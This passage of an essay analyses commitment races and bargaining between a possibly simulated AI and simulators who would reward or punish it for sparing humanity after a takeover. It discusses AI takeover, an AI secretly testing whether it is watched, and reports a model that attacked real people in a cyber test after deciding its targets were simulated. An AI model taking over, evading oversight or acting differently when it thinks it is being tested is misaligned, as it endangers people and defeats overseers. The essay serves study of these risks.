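Matolcsi counters by having the AI use its early moment to make a different commitment, which his scheme rewards: never to harm humans. The AI has to stabilize the world and then modify its own code before it becomes smart or well informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts trying to test this first, the simulators treat it like an AI that attacked.

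The AI needs to bind itself before it expands, because the original and the copy won't stay in the same position. After binding itself, the AI is free to conquer the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will become more confident that it isn't in a simulation, because simulators are unlikely to create such a large world. Having already bound itself, it can still leave the humans alone, whereas an AI that had waited would by then have no reason to spare anybody.

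An example shows why the simulators have to punish testing. Suppose a paperclip maximizer thinks it has an even chance of being a copy, and a test would always give the right answer.

- If it binds itself at once, it gains ten planets as a copy and loses one as the original, for an average gain of 4.5.
- If it secretly tests first, and spares the humans only if it turns out to be a copy, it gains ten planets or loses nothing, for an average of 5.
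- If the simulators catch a copy that tests with probability d and then withhold the planets, testing is worth 5 × (1 − d). This is less than 4.5 when d is above 10%.

The simulators would need to watch an AI more closely if it gave itself only a 20% chance of being a copy, because d would have to be above 40%. They run the AI's whole mind, so they can probably catch most tests. Defining what counts as a test is harder. The AI must consider whether it is in a simulation, because otherwise it would have no reason to accept the deal, but careful reasoning about this may turn into an investigation.

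The AI would prefer to promise to spare the humans only while it can't rule out that it is in a simulation. The simulators have no reason to reward this promise, since the original AI would drop it as soon as it knew that it was real. They want the AI to commit to sparing the humans whatever it learns later.

The AI can make this commitment only if it has heard of the proposal or at least guessed it, whereas the commitment to ignore threats is best made in ignorance. Publishing the proposal therefore helps the simulators by giving the AI a reason to make the first commitment and less time to make the second in ignorance. But publication doesn't force the AI to choose as Matolcsi hopes. An AI that has read everything can still decide that the safest policy is never to bargain with simulators, though it will then be responding to what it knows about them.

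### What current models do when they suspect a test

Current models often consider whether their situation is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic's own audits looked inside the models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum user cheema discusses these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

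Believing that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

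An AI can suspect a laboratory test from ordinary evidence about its surroundings. Developers test models all the time, the scenarios often look artificial, and the testers are nearby people who may retrain the model or decide not to release it. Nelson's AI has to suspect that it is a copy and that its whole world is a simulation, work out who would run such a simulation and what they want, and care about what they will do. The two suspicions can have opposite effects. Mythos 5 treated the people as simulated and attacked them, whereas the deterrent works only on an AI that spares possibly simulated people because someone outside the simulation cares about them.

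There is better evidence that training can make models care about whoever grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. But a grader is close by, and its rewards had shaped the model throughout training.

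Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raised a further question in the title of a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which he published in May and describes as speculation, he says that AIs which mainly want to do well in training and evaluations might be susceptible to remote incentives. Many of them would be satisfied with little, so simulators might not need to offer planets, but other parties could win them over just as easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) mentions a possibility that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised, in which a short-sighted AI believes that a future AI has already taken over, is simulating it, and will reward it for helping with the takeover. An AI that cared about distant simulators would then have to guess whether they were on the humans' side.

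## The cost of committing before knowing enough

An agent that commits early has to rely on what it believes at the time. A young AI may have thought about simulators for only a few seconds, and people who make a pledge today know almost nothing about the AI they hope to deter. Both would choose better commitments if they waited. But an agent that keeps thinking may work out what the other side has committed to, and if it is a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, it will then give in.

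### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI in the small game from earlier is sure it is the copy. It can either commit now to ignoring the simulators, or first find out what they will do and then adapt.

Binding itself now helps the AI only against responsive simulators, who would commit to punishing an AI that could still adapt but would relent if it couldn't. The AI would get 9 by yielding to either kind of simulator, whereas binding itself gets it 10 against responsive simulators and 0 against unconditional punishers. So it should bind itself early only if it expects more than nine responsive simulators for every unconditional punisher.

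The simulators can think for as long as they want. But they gain ten times as much from going first as the AI does, so they have a stronger incentive to commit before they have finished thinking.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares these races to the centipede game. Two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking the larger share and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing, but each wants to take the money just before the other does, so they may stop almost at once. Agents in a commitment race would likewise all gain by learning more about each other before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

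Kokotajlo argues that a superintelligence may make a disastrous commitment while it is still less wise than the people who say it would surely see the disaster coming. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to commit to it.

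Kokotajlo hopes that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for other silly arguments of that form and be too incompetent to hurt anyone, but he wouldn't count on it. He seems right not to, because an AI could be good at seizing power and still be naive about bargaining with people it has never met.

### Two ideas of a fair share

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist, and heavily punish, anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

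Both solutions are rules for picking one of the available agreements. Let each agent get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get under any agreement.

Suppose neither agent can get more than 10, and the best agreements lie on a straight line from (5, 10) to (10, 0), with A's payoff first and B's second. If A gets x on this line, B gets 20 − 2x.

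- The Nash solution maximizes x × (20 − 2x), which is largest at x = 5. The result is (5, 10).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same amount, because both have a maximum of 10. Solving x = 20 − 2x gives about (6.7, 6.7).

Both standards are reasonable, but the two AIs disagree about whether options that neither rule would select should affect what A deserves. If the line continued up to (0, 20), both solutions would be (5, 10). Ruling out every agreement that gives B more than 10 would leave the Nash solution unchanged, because it isn't one of those agreements. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move in A's favour, because B's maximum would halve and A's would stay the same.

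If A has bound itself to refuse anything below 6.7 and B to refuse anything below 10, no agreement satisfies both. They get 0 each, or less if they go on to punish each other, even though either solution would have left both better off. If they had adopted the opposite standards, A would have insisted on only 5 and B on only 6.7, and they could have agreed. If each agent picked its standard by tossing a coin, they would fight one time in four, and they would fight more often if each leaned towards the standard that suits it.

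*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) is about this kind of conflict, in which agents disagree on the principle for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them all. Such disagreement is an obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems, though not in purely cooperative games or simple social dilemmas. If developers train their AIs separately, the AIs could end up with incompatible norms, much as countries have different ideas of fairness in climate policy. The paper introduces "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances, but an agent that has bound itself to one norm can't use them.

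Matolcsi's offer of ten planets could fail for this reason. Suppose people would give up to 1,000 planets to save the Earth, and alignment has an even chance of success. If they give a cooperative AI P planets, the AI gains (P − 1)/2 planets on average, and people gain the equivalent of (1,000 − P)/2. Under both bargaining solutions, the AI's fair share is then about 500 planets. An AI that had committed to refusing less than its fair share would turn down ten, even though accepting would gain it 4.5 planets on average. If people had committed to giving at most ten, they would lose the Earth even though they would have been willing to give 500.

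### How a young AI can get its commitment wrong

An AI that defines threats too broadly, like the one on Nelson's 2007 list that resists all rewards and punishments, will refuse offers it would have welcomed if it had thought longer. A simulated copy of this AI would lose the ten planets Matolcsi describes. The original would also have to turn away a friendly neighbour who arrives much later and openly offers it a star for its makers.

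An AI that defines threats too narrowly can be exploited. If it uses Parfit's definition, it ignores only threats that would leave the other side worse off if carried out. Simulators could avoid this by assigning the punishment to someone who enjoys it, or by arranging things so that switching off a disobedient copy saves them money. The AI would then give in, since its commitment to ignore threats wouldn't apply.

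Kokotajlo has considered an agent that checks each action it considers for signs that somebody is exploiting it. An adversary that can run the agent repeatedly could search for a demand that passes the check. He suggests that the agent could count any demand found this way as exploitation too. Against simulators, this fix would make the definition too broad again, because Matolcsi's simulators also run copies and could adjust their offer until the copies accepted it. Kokotajlo's other idea is to let the agent revise the check through moral and philosophical reasoning, as judges reinterpret a constitution. That would make mistakes less permanent, but it would also make the agent's refusals harder for others to predict.

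Even with a good definition, the AI can be wrong about how many simulators are unconditional punishers. Suppose it puts their share at 5% and binds itself to ignore all threats. It expects 9.5 on average, more than the 9 it would get by yielding. If the true share is 30%, its average is only 7. A little more thought might have corrected the estimate, but the AI can no longer act on the correction.

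### Pledging to punish minds that nobody could deter

Simulators who pledge early to punish every AI that harms humans will also be bound to punish minds they never considered. Nelson lists several, such as an AI whose makers programmed it to be certain that its world is real. No threat could have changed what such an AI did. Punishing its copy saves nobody in the failed world and does not benefit the survivors, and it is cruel if the copy can suffer.

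How much this matters depends on how bad the punishment is. With the payoffs used earlier, the pledge is worthwhile if fewer than ten in eleven AIs are beyond deterrence. If the simulators come to think that punishing a mind for something it couldn't help is so wrong that they count it as a loss of 10 instead of 1, the limit falls to one in two.

With more thought, they could have made an exception for these minds. They could safely have exempted an AI whose makers left it unable to consider simulators, since nothing it decided could have depended on the pledge. But if they had exempted every AI that can't be deterred, an AI could have qualified by modifying itself, as in the objection of May 2010. Anyone who pledges hastily could easily miss this distinction and either punish blameless AIs or give every AI a way out. The distinction is also hard to draw for an AI whose training made it likely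 to modify itself in this way.

Kokotajlo worries about hasty commitments by aligned AIs in general. He thinks that if people build an AI with good values and it ends up fighting other value systems all over the universe, they will wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

### Early beliefs that an agent cannot outgrow

Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents don't escape the problem, even though they can learn as much as they like and still act on the policy that looked best beforehand.

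Somebody tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An agent that has seen heads and cares only about what happens next will refuse to pay, whereas an updateless agent will pay.

The bet could instead depend on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that expects this bet has a reason to settle its policy before working out the digit, because once it knows the answer, it may stop caring about the other case. But knowing more mathematics is useful in many other ways. Soto concludes that any piece of knowledge can improve some of an agent's decisions and weaken its position in others. Much of what a young AI knows about simulators is like the digit of pi, because it can't observe them and has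 to work out what they would do.

An updateless agent resolves this trade-off using its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything else. If the prior implies that most other agents will back down, the agent's policy will be aggressive, and two such agents will end up in conflict because neither backs down. Soto points out that an agent that has thought about commitment races for three seconds doesn't have a good picture of what it might be missing.

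Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this description. An updateless agent responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent is punishing it for having learned something. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said it still has to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. He thinks no rule for deciding this works for every set of beliefs an agent might have. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may end up in conflict, just like agents with different ideas of fairness.

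Matolcsi's ban on testing shows that Yudkowsky and Soto each have a point. Matolcsi's simulators need the ban because an ordinary AI would stop sparing people once it learned that it was real. An updateless AI that thought the bargain was good at the start would keep it whatever the test showed, so it could safely learn the result, as Yudkowsky says. But as Soto points out, whether the bargain looked good at the start depends on how likely the AI then thought anyone was to simulate it.

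Soto does not think we can assume that superintelligences will be clever enough to solve this problem. He considers that assumption reasonable for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not for a task like beating a copy of yourself. As all the players get smarter, they find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will converge on one approach to updatelessness and coordinate easily.

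One commenter on his post proposed a compromise in which an agent is updateless about observations but takes full account of anything it learns by calculation. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto answered that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of knowledge, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of ignoring their own calculations. The commenter accepted that the agent would sometimes lose as a result. A young AI could lose a lot, because it knows about the simulators' commitments mainly through calculation. It would avoid rash commitments but yield to any simulators whose punishment it could predict.

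### Commitments that can take in new ideas

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) offers a partial remedy. It distinguishes being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan even when it discovers a possibility that its prior left out. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best by that revised prior.

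Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if he swerves and she goes straight, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that she will go straight whatever he does, so always going straight gets her 0. A "crazy" predictor, like an unconditional punisher, ignores her policy and always goes straight. If c is the probability that the predictor is crazy, always going straight gets her −10c on average. Swerving whenever he goes straight gets her −1, which is better if c is above 1/10.

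Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to always go straight. She realizes that the predictor might be crazy only when he unexpectedly goes straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and risks a crash. If she is open-minded and decides that c, her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, should have been 1/2, she swerves. But if she decides that it should have been 1/20, she keeps going straight, even though this predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her choice and swerved. By being open-minded, she corrects the omission in her prior, but she still can't act on everything she has since learned.

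It also gives a normal predictor a way to exploit her. He can go straight so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from such manipulation. They describe a version of the agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever doing so would make it exploitable. They prefer the exploitable version, because the other one can commit Alice to a policy that she now considers a bad bet.

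An open-minded AI that had bound itself to ignore threats could still spare humanity when it first came across the idea of unconditional punishers. But people could publish the idea without intending to punish anyone, and the AI might spare them just because it had read the idea. The AI would also have to come across the idea before it had killed everyone.

Simulators could be open-minded too. If they realized that nobody could have deterred some minds, they could drop their pledge to punish those minds. But they could then be manipulated in the same way, for instance by a copy that came up with a new moral argument against punishing it.

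Others have since defended the idea. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as letting an agent make some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. It says ordinary updateless decision theory in some senses doesn't learn. In Demski's example, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it lives among lizards who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards, but it keeps acting to please them. A young AI that started out too confident that some peculiar kind of simulator exists could get stuck in the same way.

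Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. One possible reason is that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An AI that expects to be simulated therefore has a particular incentive to give up its open-mindedness.

### Learning without studying the other side

Kokotajlo has suggested a more modest precaution. The AI would keep learning about the world and the theory of bargaining, but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found a bargaining strategy with good properties. This requires only a small commitment, and he thinks things might mostly work out if agents are smart enough to make it before they accidentally learn too much about each other.

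Wei Dai was less optimistic, pointing out that people are bad at handling threats. Many would give in to empty ones, such as the threat of hell, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from people or defer to them might do no better. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs that defer to humans would handle threats roughly as well as humans do, and said that this accounts for a good part of the risk of really nasty conflict. But he expected AIs to be much better than humans by default.

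A young AI trained on public text already knows the general idea of simulators, so it can't avoid the subject altogether. It could still settle its general policy on threats before working out whether simulators would punish an AI that had bound itself. To do this, it has to recognize which line of thought is dangerous without following it very far. It also can't put the question off for long if it is about to take over the world and has to decide what to do with the people in it.

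The simulators can follow Kokotajlo's advice more easily because they decide when to run the first copy. Until then, they can take as long as they like to work out which minds they would be willing to punish.

### Whether there is any hurry

Much of the danger disappears if neither side is short of time. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, makes this case, starting from a scenario in which the simulators are the victims. In 2050, people with an aligned superintelligence simulate ways history could have gone, and find one in which an AI has taken over to make paperclips. The AI has guessed that somebody is watching. It announces that it will one day simulate its watchers, and will torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. Switching it off doesn't help, because something like it may exist elsewhere and carry out the threat. The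 people check its code, find that the threat is sincere, and give in.

According to the post, their mistake was to look before making themselves unable to concede to threats and committing to do an aggressor half as much harm as it did them.

If both sides do this, they may bind themselves to incompatible demands, but the author saw no reason for them to hurry. An agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other side and reads that side's commitments, and before it has used so much computing power on the decision that nobody else could simulate it and read the result. Neither deadline is close, and an agent can postpone the first for as long as it likes by not looking at the other side's commitments. Both sides therefore have time to find compatible demands, and the post adds a rule for limiting the damage if those demands overlap slightly.

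This is plausible for two mature superintelligences in distant parts of the universe, the case the author had in mind. It applies fairly well to simulators, though they need to publish early if they want a young AI to read their pledge. The young AI has less time. Its makers may notice what it is planning and switch it off, or another AI may act first, so it has to decide what to do about the humans while its ideas about simulators are still crude.

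The author soon had doubts about the first deadline. The argument depends on an agent learning about the other side only when it deliberately simulates it. But an agent deciding what to commit to may imagine the other side by accident, accurately enough for the other side's threats to influence it. On 13 April, the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The doubt seems especially serious for a young AI, since even a rough guess about the simulators may make it give in.

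Three days later, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose an agent has bound itself to resist all ultimatums, and then considers making an exception for anyone who became immovable before realizing that the exception would exist. Yielding to them would save it from some pointless fights. The exception also wouldn't encourage anyone to become immovable, since it excludes everyone it could have influenced. But if agents make such exceptions, becoming immovable is a winning strategy after all, provided the agent who becomes immovable doesn't yet know this.

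Another commenter on the post said that refusing an immovable agent can still be worthwhile because it punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. The author at first thought this was impossible if the agent that made that decision was too simple to predict the refusal, but later allowed that a complex mind's decisions may be made of simpler parts, some of which a simpler mind could imagine. The accidental imagining that threatened the first argument might therefore also discourage agents from making themselves immovable.

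Simulators would have a similar reason to make an exception for a young AI that had committed to ignoring all threats without ever considering who might be simulating it. Punishing it would leave them worse off, and sparing it would not encourage other AIs to commit on purpose. The exception would not cover an AI that had read about it and committed in the hope of benefiting.

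## When both sides are bound, and the proposal to refuse at random

If neither side makes such an exception, the result is the standoff, in which neither can adapt when it learns about the other.

### Where the damage falls

Both the world where alignment failed and the world where it succeeded suffer damage. In the first, the AI takes over and kills everyone, and nobody there can punish it. In the second, the simulators run a copy of the AI, watch it take over a simulated Earth and then punish it, although it has harmed nobody outside the simulation. If the simulated people are conscious, they die too, so the simulators add to the deaths even though they set out to save lives.

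Almost nobody gains anything in return, and the punishment rescues no one. The AI in base reality gets to use the Earth, which it would otherwise have left alone, but it takes a large risk by doing so, because it can't rule out being the copy.

A standoff over a reward does less harm. If an AI has bound itself to refuse Matolcsi's ten planets, the people in the failed world still die, but the copy ends up on a server and the simulators keep their planets.

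### Parfit's island

Parfit tells a story in which a threat-ignorer meets a threat-fulfiller. You and he share a desert island and can't hide your dispositions from each other. You turn yourself into a threat-fulfiller and force him to work for you by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. He can't escape by killing you, because the bomb goes off unless you regularly dial a secret number. You only have to leave his life worth living, since otherwise he would have nothing to lose by refusing.

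Parfit frees himself from a threat by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. He remarks that the threatener was foolish not to threaten to ignore this change in him, as an unconditional punisher would have.

Then, by bad luck, you forget for a moment that he has changed, and you threaten to blow you both up unless he hands over a coconut he has just picked. He refuses, and you carry out the threat.

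Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, because he was almost certain to gain his freedom and ran only a small risk. But he thinks it was irrational to refuse you the coconut, since he knew that this would be disastrous for him and better for no one. He calls himself "rationally irrational". Believing that ignoring threats is always rational can benefit someone, but that doesn't make the belief true, just as the Earth would not be flat because a false theory of rationality required people to believe it was.

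An updateless agent would judge the refusal as part of the policy. Suppose freedom is worth 100 to Parfit, slavery 1 and death 0, and there is a 1% chance that you will forget. A policy of always refusing is worth 99, and one of giving in is worth 1. He can't have freedom without being willing to refuse, because you would foresee that he would give in, and you would keep him as a slave.

Parfit could accept these numbers and still call the refusal irrational. The disagreement matters because an AI that shares his view will give in when the threat arrives, unless it has made itself unable to do so beforehand, while an updateless AI will refuse without that preparation.

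But the updateless argument also supports your policy of carrying out threats. That policy got you a long period of free labour, which you could not have had if you were the sort to hold back when somebody refused. Both the refusal and the explosion follow from policies that looked good beforehand. On the island, the two policies conflict only because you forget something, but a young AI and its simulators can end up in a similar conflict without forgetting anything, since each may bind itself before it knows what the other has done.

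### Accepting five times in six

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sane agents don't get into this position. In a comment under *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that commitment races happen only between agents who in some sense act like idiots when they meet somebody who seems committed.

His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players can share $10. One demands a share, and if the other rejects the demand, both get nothing. If you consider $5 each to be fair and the other player demands $6, Yudkowsky proposes that you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so a fair demand would have earned more. How early the other player committed to $6 makes no difference, because your response depends only on the demand.

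More generally, if the other player's fair share is f, you accept a demand of d with a probability just under f/d. For a fair share of $5, this gives:

| Demand | Chance that you accept | Demander's average | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5** | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| **$6** | just under 83% | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| **$7** | just under 71% | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| **$8** | just under 63% | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
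| **$9** | just under 56% | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Yudkowsky lowers the probability of accepting a little more for larger demands, so that demanding more than a fair share always leaves the demander worse off on average. He doesn't intend the refusals as retaliation, since an unfair demand may be an honest mistake.

Rejecting every unfair demand would also discourage greed, but you would get nothing whenever someone made one. Under Yudkowsky's rule, you accept unfair offers as often as you can without making greed profitable. A commenter under Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post defending the rule, suggested a simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the fraction of the money you are offered. This also makes an even split the other player's best choice, but it wastes more money, because you accept an offer of $4 out of $10 only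 40% of the time instead of 83%.

Another commenter brought up a rock with "$9" painted on it. An agent that takes whatever it can get will accept $1 from the rock, so the rock appears to have the better strategy. But the rock gets less than $5 on average against an agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule, which is worse than a player who asks for half would do.

The rule also helps when the two sides have different ideas of fairness. In the previous section's example, one AI is bound to the Nash solution and the other to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. B demands 10, which leaves A with 5, but A thinks B deserves only about 6.7. If A uses the rule, it accepts about two times in three, so the AIs fight about one time in three. With two rigid commitments, they would fight every time.

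One weakness is that the other player may make a second offer after a refusal. Suppose somebody demands $9, and you accept about half the time. If you refuse, they propose an even split, which you accept, so they average about $7. One participant suggested rejecting every offer except the last from someone who bargains like this, and using the rule only on that one. Another replied that people sometimes have a good reason to improve an offer, such as new information, and that you often can't tell an honest improvement from a trick. The problem matters less here because the original AI has no contact with the simulators, so they can't follow a refusal with a better offer.

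### When refusal costs both sides more

In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. If a refusal hurts the other side more than that, you can discourage it by refusing less often. Suppose a threatener gains g if you give in, loses c if it has to carry out the threat, and could have had f from a fair arrangement. The threat earns it less than f as long as you give in with a probability below

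(f + c)/(g + c).

If c is zero, this rule is the same as the earlier one. In the game of Chicken from the first section, g is 1, c is 1,000 and f is 0. Against someone who has thrown out the steering wheel, you can swerve just under 1,000 times in 1,001. The other driver then does no better by throwing out the wheel than if you both swerved. Your average loss is about 2, compared with 1,000 if you never swerved.

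### Ten planets at random

The rule works fairly well for Matolcsi's offer. In the previous section's example, where people would give up to 1,000 planets to save the Earth, the fair payment was about 500. A deal on those terms is worth the equivalent of about 250 planets to each side on average. If people offer only ten planets, their gain rises to 495, so an AI that follows the rule accepts with a probability of about 250/495, just over one half.

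An AI bound to reject every unfair offer would have killed everybody in every failed world. This AI, which refuses at random, spares the people in about half of them, and people on average gain no more from their low offer than from a fair one. If they had offered 300 planets, the AI would have accepted about 71% of the time.

It makes sense for the AI to accept sometimes because both sides do better with the deal than without it. They disagree only about how to divide the benefit.

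### When the fair answer is nothing

A pure threat creates no benefit to share. If the simulators offer the AI nothing and only threaten to punish it, an AI that compares this with a world without simulators will conclude that it owes them nothing. The fair share f is then zero, so f/d is zero whatever they demand, and under Yudkowsky's rule the AI always refuses. Simulators who have bound themselves to punish will still do so, so the rule doesn't end the standoff.

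Counting what the simulators lose by punishing the AI changes this only slightly. In the small game from earlier, they gain 10 if the AI yields and lose 1 if they punish it, so the AI can yield with a probability just under (0 + 1)/(10 + 1), or one time in eleven. If they lost nothing by punishing it, the AI could never yield. The rule therefore makes an AI least willing to give in when the threatener would lose least by carrying out the threat, and simulators lose very little by switching off a copy. A young AI also may not know how much the simulators would lose by punishing it. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in.

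The simulators could use the rule as well. If the AI could have 10, they might consider it fair for it to give up a tenth and keep 9. They can make it unprofitable for the AI to ignore them and try for all 10 by relenting with a probability just under 9/10, which means punishing slightly more than one copy in ten. If the AI thinks it has an even chance of being the original, they have to punish slightly more than one in five.

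This improves on punishing every copy because it prevents most of the pointless punishment while giving an AI that can still adapt the same reason to spare people. But it saves nobody from an AI that has already bound itself. The threat also takes only about a tenth of the resources to maintain, so an AI using the rule would yield only about one time in a hundred.

Both sides can therefore follow Yudkowsky's advice and still end up in a standoff, though a milder one. The AI thinks it owes the simulators nothing, and they think it owes them a tenth. The rule limits how much both sides lose from such a disagreement but doesn't settle it.

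### Whether an early AI would be sane enough

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Yudkowsky's comment, since an agent that refuses unfair demands even when refusing leaves it worse off isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. He expected agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these cases safely, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be among them.

Experts asked to explain rationality today would probably offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or the advice to respond as well as possible to what others do. All of these are consequentialist in the narrow sense. People might deliberately build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might pick it up from its surroundings while young. The theory would also work well in most situations, particularly those without other agents. By the time the AI could make itself more sophisticated, it might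 already be thinking about commitment races and be caught in one.

Another commenter at first thought that researchers had more or less solved the problem, but then remembered groups of people who had a similar one. They tried hard to be rational and to cooperate, but they followed slightly different principles and ended up punishing each other for violations.

Wei Dai's doubts went further. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and said that others seemed stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalize the reasoning and incorporate it into a decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that there is no neat solution and that everyone will try to win the races by being as clever as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

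Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution should have, which ruled out some naive proposals, and hadn't meant to say that he could derive a solution from first principles. This is a large concession in the case of simulators, because the rule takes the fair share as given, and a decision theory would have to explain how an AI that has never met its simulators should work out that share.

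### Opponents who do not adapt

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the most detailed criticism of the rule in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He argues that demanding a fair share and randomly refusing unfair demands solves the whole problem only if virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining follow the same policy, or if the other agents choose their policies in response to yours.

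He sees no reason to be confident of the second. You don't choose your policy in response to theirs, so that they can't exploit you, and they may reason the same way. They may also expect many agents to give in to demands that are plainly unconditional.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose people who follow the rule accept a demand for $9 just often enough that it earns $4.90 on average, while a fair demand earns $5. If the demander can't tell them from pushovers, who accept anything, demanding $9 becomes the better choice once more than about one person in forty is a pushover. The others can make up for this by refusing more often. With no pushovers, they could accept a demand for $9 almost 56% of the time, but if one person in ten is a pushover, they should accept it only 51% of the time. If more than five people in nine are pushovers, demanding $9 earns more than a fair demand even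 if everyone else always refuses. Simulators who bind themselves before they look at any copies are in the demander's position, and they may reasonably expect some young AIs to be pushovers.

A commenter on Samin's post pointed out that even an agent that never gives in to threats will get out of the way of a rolling boulder or a charging animal, so a threatener has a reason to look like one. Samin answered that the agent should ask why the boulder is there. It should dodge a boulder that nobody sent, but not one that somebody sent, or turned into, because they expected it to dodge. By this standard, simulators who bind themselves in order to influence AIs are making a threat, and the AI should refuse. Simulators who would punish murderers in any case are more like the boulder that nobody sent. A young AI would have to guess the simulators' reasons without having met them.

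### Whether superintelligences would converge

If all superintelligences reasoned about bargaining in the same way, they might agree on what is fair without communicating. Yudkowsky has long suspected something like this. He says he invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew everything about each other would have to betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. He suggests being just as suspicious of the idea that one player of the ultimatum game could get $9 simply by moving first in logical order.

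DiGiovanni replied that the analogy doesn't settle the matter. In a commitment race, agents choose without knowing everything about each other. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, one agent might insist on an arrangement that leaves the other barely better off than mutual betrayal would. In games that treat the players differently, more than one arrangement can look fair. He also pointed out that well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in decision theory's standard thought experiments.

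DiGiovanni accepts that very capable agents will probably converge on the best methods for many kinds of problems. But in bargaining, the best method depends on which agents you expect to meet, so two AIs with different histories may learn different lessons. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may model a situation differently or use different shortcuts to approximate the theory. A young AI and the superintelligence that simulates it are likely to differ in all these ways. The young AI is newly powerful and has spent its existence among people who could switch it off, while the superintelligence has been secure for a long time.

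Soto added that Yudkowsky's rule makes sense only if you expect the other side to adapt to you. The other side could instead try to make you adapt. It could check which standard of fairness you use and punish you more the further that standard is from its own. Your best response would then be to adopt its standard. Soto thinks the other side has about as good a reason to do this to you as you have to use the rule against it.

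In the ultimatum game, the other player can't read your thoughts, but simulators can read a copy's code. They could announce that they will punish any AI that believes it owes them nothing, whether or not it attacks anyone. An AI could respond by resolving to ignore attempts to influence its idea of fairness, and the commitment race would start again, this time over what the AI considers fair.

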